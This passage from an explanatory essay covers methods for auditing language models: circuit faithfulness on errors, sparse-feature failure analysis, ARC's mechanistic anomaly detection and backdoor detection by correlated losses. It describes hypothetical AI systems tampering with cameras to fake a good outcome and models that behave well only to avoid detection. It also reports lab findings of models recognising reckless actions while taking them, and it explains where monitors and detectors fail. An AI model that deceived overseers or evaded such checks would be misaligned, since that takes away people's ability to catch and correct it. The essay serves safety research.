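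For any fixed group width, the list would eventually stop growing, but perhaps not within a feasible sample. If the computation varies in six independent ways, dividing each into only ten intervals gives a million groups. If the auditor makes the groups finer as more data arrive, the list may never stop growing.

*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) describes a similar effect in estimates of how much of a language model's output range is still unsampled. Grouping outputs by wording puts paraphrases in separate groups, which raises the estimate.

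If a model recombines parts, almost every input may use a different selection of them, so the estimated unseen mass would stay close to 100% however many inputs the auditor collected. A list of individual parts would level off sooner. But 1,000 parts form 499,500 pairs, and a sample that includes every part may still miss a pair that causes trouble.

### Explanations that leave out the mistakes

Even with perfect coverage, an audit will miss faults if its explanations leave them out. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested whether circuits reproduce a model's errors as well as its correct answers. They gave GPT-2 small 100,000 prompts about which of two people receives an object, and it preferred the wrong name in 884. They then tested four circuits for this task, including the 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by hand. With everything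 outside the circuits set to average values, the circuits matched the model on 97.3–99.5% of the prompts it got right, but on only 11.4–41.7% of those it got wrong, and gave the correct name on the rest.

The hand-built circuit had a faithfulness of 0.956 but reproduced only 15.2% of the model's errors, partly because faithfulness is an average over all prompts and errors are too rare to affect it much. The gap also appears where errors are common. Gemma 2 2B got 38% of the science questions used to find a circuit wrong, yet a circuit with 1% of the connections matched 80% of its correct answers and only 54% of its errors. Many errors are also close calls that a small change can reverse. When Zhang and colleagues compared right and wrong answers that were equally close, some gaps on the science questions shrank, but all the gaps on the name task remained.

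The researchers then looked for what the hand-built circuit had left out. They added 63 outputs of attention heads at particular word positions and tested the larger circuit on new prompts:

| Circuit | Errors reproduced | Correct answers reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.2% | 99.3% |
| With the 63 additions | 75.1% | 98.9% |

Random additions of the same kind reproduced at most 41% of the errors. A general bias toward the wrong name reproduced only 20%, so the 63 additions seem to capture something about the prompts that caused errors.

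The larger circuit reproduced 137 errors that the original had missed. In 107 of them, giving the added heads information from "snack" instead of the original object, such as "bone", restored the correct name. The object influenced the heads that normally steer the model away from the repeated name. These errors therefore came mostly from extra influences on the usual mechanism, as in a graded mixture, rather than from a separate strategy for wrong answers. An auditor who listed only the original circuit would have found the main mechanism but missed the influences that made it fail.

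### Reading failures from sparse features

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, started from the failures instead. They ran GPT-2 small on 300 prompts of the same kind and looked for sparse autoencoder features that were more active when it failed. Of 24,576 features, 146 differed significantly between failures and successes. The strongest had an automatic label about cryptographic keys.

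That feature was active almost only when the object in the prompt was "the keys". The model failed on 42 of those 45 prompts and on only 19 of the other 255. It would be natural to conclude that the model confuses door keys with encryption keys, but the researchers' checks didn't support this:

- **Removing the feature:** accuracy on the "keys" prompts went from 6.7% to 4.4%, when it should have risen.
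- **Using the raw activations:** a simple classifier predicted failure about as well from these as from the 100 strongest features.
- **Repeating the audit:** across five random sets of prompts, the model always failed on at least 75% of the "keys" prompts, but this feature came first only once.

The audit found a real weakness but suggested the wrong cause. The weakness may not concern the choice between names, because after "gave the keys to" the model may have continued with a word that was neither name. Moghadasi and Ghaderi counted any first word other than the right name as a failure, which helps explain why their failure rate was 20% when Zhang and colleagues found under 1%.

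### How laboratories use internal features

Developers' recent audits mostly use internal features to investigate particular concerns. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* compares the model's internal representations at different stages of training and describes an experiment that suppresses its representations of being tested. Anthropic also used sparse autoencoder features and attribution graphs to assess Claude Opus 4.6, and called them "practical tools for investigating model behavior". According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a method used in that audit to translate activations into ordinary language showed that the model sometimes represented being tested without mentioning it.

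Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer of Claude Mythos Preview, about two-thirds of the way through the model. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary, the auditors used gradients to find features that influenced the model's behaviour, with labels such as "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion". The audit of the later Mythos 5 used internal analyses in a similar way, and Anthropic concluded from them that the model recognises some of its reckless actions as transgressive while it takes them.

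None of these uses requires a complete list of strategies, because the auditors start with a worrying behaviour or concept and look for related activity. But the choice of tool can affect the interpretation. In *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, Peiris (2026) points out that the Mythos Preview report doesn't give results from both of its main tools, emotion vectors and sparse features, for the episodes that matter most for alignment, so it is unclear whether the emotion vectors track something like an emotion or just the type of situation.

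Some audits filter the list of features before the auditor sees it. *AuditBench* (2026) tests auditing methods on models with hidden behaviours. In one version, an AI auditor receives features from 50 prompts, after another model has removed any it classifies as low-level or syntactic. This makes the list manageable, but it could also remove a superficial textual cue that the model relies on, as an image classifier might rely on a copyright tag.

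The best argument for these methods is that one confirmed fault is valuable even if the list is incomplete. Lapuschkin and colleagues could show that their classifier relied on the tag to recognise horses by finding the tag and then adding or removing it, without knowing every other way the classifier recognised horses. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) similarly recommends using sparse features only to select cases for closer review, alongside ordinary checks on a model's outputs.

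Finding no faults in a sample shows only that faults are probably rare. If an auditor could recognise a fault in any single explanation and found none across 30,000 random inputs, they could be 95% confident that faults affect fewer than about 1 in 10,000 similar inputs. A model that answers a million such requests a day could still give up to about 100 faulty answers daily.

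## Can an auditor flag an unusual mechanism without a list of the usual ones?

An auditor could check each answer as the model produces it, without listing the model's strategies in advance. Mechanistic anomaly detection aims to flag an output when the mechanism behind it differs from the one the model uses on a set of trusted inputs. The auditor doesn't have to describe either mechanism or have an example of the fault.

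### The diamond in the vault

The idea comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Paul Christiano directs. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) describes a diamond in a vault with cameras, and a model that predicts what the cameras will show over the next hour. The model might predict that they will show the diamond because it will still be there, or because someone will tamper with the cameras. ELK, or eliciting latent knowledge, means getting a model to reveal what it knows when people can't check its output.

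The difference matters most if an AI system uses such predictions to choose its actions. Suppose it considers a million plans and carries out the one whose predicted picture looks best. If tampering with the cameras is easier than guarding the diamond, the system may choose to tamper. The auditor has only trusted examples, in which the cameras showed the diamond because it was there. The hope is that tampering leads to the same prediction through a different mechanism, which the auditor could detect inside the model.

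### When is it easy to tell two mechanisms apart?

Christiano's simplest example is a program that outputs 1 if A(x) or B(x) is true. The program has two mechanisms for producing a 1, and an auditor can find out which one did so by checking A and B separately. If both are true, the output can't be attributed to just one of them, and the same problem arises when a language model blends several mechanisms.

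Another example uses the determinant, which for a 2 × 2 table with rows (a, b) and (c, d) is ad − bc. It can be zero for two reasons:

- **Missing entries:** the rows (0, 3) and (0, 5) give 0 × 5 − 3 × 0 = 0.
- **Cancellation:** the rows (1, 2) and (2, 4) give 1 × 4 − 2 × 2 = 0.

We can tell these apart by replacing every non-zero entry with a new random number. The first determinant stays at zero, but the second almost certainly changes. For example, the rows (3, 1) and (2, 5) give a determinant of 13.

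Christiano conjectured that there is always an efficient way to tell clearly distinct mechanisms apart, and knew of no counterexample, but gave only about a 20% chance that some formal version is both true and strong enough to rule out tampering. The conjecture covers every possible computation, so failing to find a counterexample is weak evidence for it. Counterexamples are also hard to search for without a precise definition of "distinct mechanisms".

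### A number that passes for a prime

The hardest case Christiano found is the Fermat primality test. It tests whether a number n is prime by choosing a random number a and checking whether aⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by n. Every prime passes, but most other numbers fail for many choices of a. For example, 15 fails when a is 2, because 2¹⁵ is 32,768, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 15, not 2.

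The number 561 is 3 × 11 × 17, but it passes for every a:

1. If a prime p does not divide a, then aᵖ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p.
2. For the primes 3, 11 and 17, p − 1 is 2, 10 and 16. All three divide 560, so a⁵⁶⁰ also leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any of these primes that does not divide a. Multiplying by a shows that a⁵⁶¹ and a leave the same remainder.
3. If one of the primes does divide a, then a⁵⁶¹ and a both leave a remainder of 0.
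4. The difference a⁵⁶¹ − a is therefore a multiple of 3, 11 and 17, and so of 561.

Numbers like 561 are called Carmichael numbers. A prime passes the test because its only prime factor is itself, whereas 561 passes because of a coincidence among its three prime factors, so the result doesn't distinguish the two cases.

Suppose a model has learned the Fermat test from examples that included no Carmichael numbers, and we use it to search for a large prime with some further property. If that property is rare among primes but common among other numbers, the search may return a Carmichael number. Similarly, a search for plans that produce good camera pictures may return one that involves tampering.

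A small change to the test separates the two cases. When divided by 561, 2¹⁴⁰ leaves a remainder of 67, and its square, 2²⁸⁰, leaves a remainder of 1. If n is prime, a number's square leaves a remainder of 1 only if the number itself leaves a remainder of 1 or n − 1, so 561 cannot be prime. The Miller–Rabin test uses this check. The Fermat test is therefore not a counterexample to the conjecture, but mathematicians knew the test long before they found a version that also detects Carmichael numbers.

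### Having a discriminator and being able to build one

Benton, who replied to Christiano's argument online, pointed out that the conjecture could mean two things:

- For every model, there is an efficient program that identifies the mechanism at work on any input.
- There is an efficient procedure that takes any model and constructs such a program.

Primality testing satisfies the first, but nobody knows a general procedure for turning the Fermat test into a better one. An auditor needs something like the second, because a new model doesn't come with a program for identifying its mechanisms.

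Christiano replied that the second version is too strong, because someone could scramble a program so thoroughly that no efficient procedure could recover its structure. Christiano's weaker version gives the procedure a hint, as long as the hint is no harder to learn than the model. If training can find a scrambled program, it should also find the key that unscrambles it.

Another reply argued that the Fermat example only shows a lack of ability, since a model can't learn about a kind of tampering that never affected its training data. Christiano answered that the danger comes from tampering whose results the model can predict. A model that runs the Fermat test correctly predicts that 561 will pass, so a search can find 561 even if nothing in the model represents the difference between 561 and a prime. This seems right, so an auditor can't always rely on the model to represent that something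 is wrong.

If some mechanisms are impossible to tell apart, developers would need other defences, such as sensors that are much harder to fool. One reply suggested putting a tag inside the diamond that continually proves its identity with a cryptographic secret.

### Where ARC's programme stands

Anomaly detection is no longer ARC's main focus. In a 2026 overview, an ARC researcher calls it an optional part of the plan that is "mostly on the back burner" and says that nobody has turned the hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

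ARC now tries to estimate how a network behaves on average by analysing its weights, instead of assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Estimating the catastrophe's probability directly would take about 10¹⁸ random samples, but estimating each condition's probability separately and multiplying the results would take only about 3 million. An auditor could then assess faults too rare to appear in a sample, but would first have to show that the conditions are independent.

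ARC also wants to monitor training and record structure as it forms. This addresses the problem of scrambled programs, because the structure may be much easier to find during training than in the finished weights.

David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, argues in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) that some facts have to go unexplained, such as that "Obama" often follows "Barack". But if researchers can take that fact as given, they might also take "the model behaves well when asked" as given, and so miss a model that behaves well only to avoid detection. Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC now aims to explain everything a network computes, and will accept only facts about its input data as given. Simple facts about the data would be preferable to complicated ones, and a claim about the model's good behaviour is about as complicated as the model. This standard is clearer, but ARC has not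 yet shown that it works on networks trained on real data.

Jacob Hilton, ARC's vice president of research, counts false alarms in anomaly detection among the most serious objections. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He thinks good explanations of neural networks very likely exist, but puts the chance that finding them is tractable below 50%. If the programme is going to fail, there is a significant chance this will be clear within 6 to 12 months.

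### Measuring distance from normal activity

Other researchers have tested simpler detectors that don't require an explanation of the model. In an early test, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when a prompt mentioned Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentioned Bob. In the addition task, for example, Bob's answers add one to the first digit of the sum, so 12 + 14 becomes 36.

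For each prompt, the researchers used a simple classifier at every layer to read from the activations whether a statement was true. They put the classifiers' outputs in a list, x, and calculated its distance from the lists for easy Alice prompts:

distance = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here μ is the average list for those prompts, and Σ records how much the outputs vary and how closely they vary together. Suppose two outputs each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The point (2, 2) then has a distance of 2.1, while (2, −2) has a distance of 8.9, because the two outputs usually rise and fall together. The distance can therefore be large for an unusual combination of values, even if each value is ordinary by itself.

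The researchers measured success by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen unusual example as more anomalous than a randomly chosen normal one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The best detectors averaged 0.95 at separating hard Bob prompts from hard Alice prompts. They did worse on three datasets where the model had barely learned to answer differently for Bob.

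The two mechanisms probably share many steps. In the middle layers, classifiers trained only on Alice prompts could usually identify the correct answer on Bob prompts. The models seem to have computed the correct answer in both cases and then used it differently. A detector can therefore sometimes work even when the mechanisms overlap.

This distance works best when normal activity forms a single cloud. If a network represents normal inputs as points on a circle of radius 1, each point has a distance of 1.4, but the empty centre has a distance of 0. An input that landed there would look more normal than any trusted example.

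Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) later found, in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, that detectors worked well on some tasks but none did so across all models and tasks. They concluded that the methods might suit low-stakes uses but would need to improve for high-stakes ones.

### Losses that rise and fall together

A newer method changes the model's weights slightly and checks which answers become less certain together. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, reason that these changes should affect two answers similarly if both depend on the same mechanism. If a model recognises two aeroplanes by their wings, damage to its wing detector should affect both answers. The same damage should affect an aeroplane label differently if the label comes from a hidden pattern in the image.

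The researchers make a long series of small random changes to the weights, while keeping them close to their trained values and keeping the model accurate on normal inputs. After each change, they measure the loss on every trusted example and on the new input. The auditor doesn't know the right answer for the new input, so its loss measures how improbable the model's own original answer has become. The basic score is

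score(x) = average over trusted z of corr[ℓ(z; w), ℓ(x, ŷ; w)]

where ŷ is the model's original answer to x, ℓ is the loss, and the correlation is taken over the changed weights, w. A low score suggests an anomaly. The table gives invented losses for five changes to the weights.

| Change | Trusted example | Ordinary input | Input with hidden pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
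| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Correlation with trusted example | 1 | 0.95 | −0.10 |

For images, averaging the correlations within each class and keeping the highest average often works better, because a normal picture of an aeroplane only has to resemble other pictures of aeroplanes.

Keenan and colleagues tested the method on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that someone trains into a model and that appear only when the input contains a trigger. BackdoorBench is a collection of image classifiers with backdoors. It rates a defence by

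rating = (fall in the attack's success rate − fall in normal accuracy + 1) / 2

where a negative fall counts as zero. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. One that reduces the attack's success from 98% to 3% and normal accuracy from 93% to 90% scores 0.96.

Across 25 combinations of attack and dataset, the best version of the method that checks one input at a time had an average rating of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defence. Using the simple average in the formula gave 0.89. When the method compared all the test inputs with one another, it scored 0.97, probably because inputs with the same trigger resemble each other. The researchers chose the threshold that gave the best rating in each case, which an auditor couldn't do without already knowing which inputs had triggers. In these models, 5% of the training images contained the trigger. When only 0.1% did, the ratings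 fell to 0.63 for the new method and 0.59 for the best existing defence.

The method also did well on language models with backdoors that made them respond with a fixed hostile phrase. The table gives AUROC.

| Model | Trigger | Training examples | Best activation-based method | Correlated losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | a fixed tag | 1,024 | 0.83 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 2 2B | a fixed tag | 4,096 | 0.97 | 1.000 |
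| Llama 3.1 8B | a fixed tag | 4,096 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 2 2B | the user is a software engineer | 16,384 | 0.76 | 0.98 |

Methods that look for unusual activations can fail when someone deliberately disguises the activations, so a detector that relies on a different signal is useful.

These language-model results are weaker evidence about mechanisms, because a detector could score well by noticing the hostile phrase, which looks nothing like a normal response. A simple text filter would also work. The method's result on a "quirky" addition model is more informative, since the model answers "True" or "False" for both Alice and Bob. With only Alice prompts as trusted examples, the version that compares all the inputs separated the two perfectly. But the Bob prompts were no harder than the trusted ones, so this was an easier test than the earlier one. The name "Bob" was also missing from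 the trusted prompts, so the method may have reacted to the unfamiliar name. Researchers could check this by adding a third character who answers correctly and seeing whether the method flags those prompts too.

The method is also slow, taking about 12 seconds per input on Gemma 2 2B, compared with about 0.1 seconds for methods that examine activations. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a faster detector first and using their method to check whatever it flags.

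### What a graded score still requires

Unlike clustering, a graded score doesn't require the auditor to choose a number of groups or decide where one strategy ends and another begins. Normal inputs can form a continuum, as long as the trusted examples cover it. But the auditor still has to decide how low a score must be to raise an alarm.

AUROC is a poor measure of how well that will work, because it averages over all thresholds. The table gives the share of unusual inputs that a detector would catch if the scores of normal and unusual inputs both followed bell curves of the same width.

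| AUROC | Caught with 5% false alarms | Caught with 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 75% | 22% |
| 0.98 | 90% | 43% |
| 0.999 | 99.7% | 90% |

Even a very good detector can produce mostly false alarms if faults are rare. Suppose 100 of a million answers are faulty, and the auditor accepts a false-alarm rate of 5%. A detector with an AUROC of 0.999 would catch nearly all 100 but also flag about 50,000 normal answers, so only one alarm in 500 would be real. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it would catch 90 and flag about 1,000 normal answers.

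The trusted examples also need to cover normal variation, which Mallen and colleagues point out is difficult when people can verify only easy examples. Suppose the distances are 2 to 4 for easy Alice prompts, 5 to 7 for hard Alice prompts and 8 to 10 for hard Bob prompts. The AUROC on hard prompts is a perfect 1, but a threshold of 4, based on the easy prompts, would flag every hard prompt, including Alice's.

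The trusted examples must have sound mechanisms as well as correct answers, because a faulty mechanism can produce a correct answer. When Keenan and colleagues made triggered images 5% of one image classifier's trusted set, the AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.93 for the simple average and from 0.997 to 0.88 for the version that averages within classes.

Blended mechanisms are harder to detect, even with a perfect trusted set. Suppose an input's loss combines a normal part, which moves exactly with the trusted examples, and an anomalous part that is independent of it and varies equally widely. If the anomalous part has a share s, the correlation with the trusted examples is

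(1 − s) / √((1 − s)² + s²)

| Anomalous share | 0 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 1 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0 |

An anomalous mechanism with a quarter share barely changes the score, but it could still decide the answer when the leading options are close.

If a model recombines many small parts, an auditor can't flag a mechanism just because it is new, since nearly every normal input also uses a new combination. If normal behaviour shades gradually into abnormal behaviour, a threshold may still be useful, but an alarm would mean that the input is far from the trusted examples, not that the model has switched strategies.

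### Planted and natural faults

Researchers test detectors on backdoors because they know which inputs the detectors should flag. Keenan and colleagues say they can't reliably obtain models that develop abnormal or deceptive reasoning on their own. But a planted backdoor may be unusually easy to detect. Its training examples typically pair one trigger with one response, which encourages the model to learn an all-or-nothing mechanism largely separate from its other behaviour.

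The researchers' explanation of why the method works also suggests this. A backdoor has to leave normal performance intact, so it should mostly use directions in the weights that barely affect how the network processes normal inputs. They checked this in a small digit classifier with about 12,500 parameters, where 90% of the squared gradient of the loss lay in 208 directions for normal images and 1,605 for images with the trigger. Even in this small network, the two groups of directions overlapped. The researchers' measure of whether detection is possible was 1.15, and any value above 1 is enough.

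A natural fault might overlap with normal behaviour much more, because it can develop from the same skills. For example, many of GPT-2 small's wrong names came from extra influences on its usual mechanism. The losses on those errors might rise and fall with the losses on correct answers, which would make the errors look normal. Researchers could test this by scoring known errors against a trusted set of correct answers.

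The best evidence that the method can detect faults nobody planted comes from adversarial examples, which are images changed slightly to make a classifier fail. On a classifier without a backdoor, the version that compares all the inputs achieved an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.98 against four kinds of attack. The classifier's weaknesses arose in ordinary training, but the attackers searched for inputs that exploited them, so these inputs may be more unusual than the ones that cause everyday errors.

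The method did worse on images that differed only slightly in type from the training data. When it checked one image at a time, it scored 0.87 and 0.80 on two datasets, while the best existing methods scored 0.91 and 0.81. Many such images are harmless, so a more sensitive detector would not necessarily be better. For example, a classifier trained on animals and vehicles may process a photograph of a house number unusually, but an auditor would still have to find out whether anything had gone wrong.
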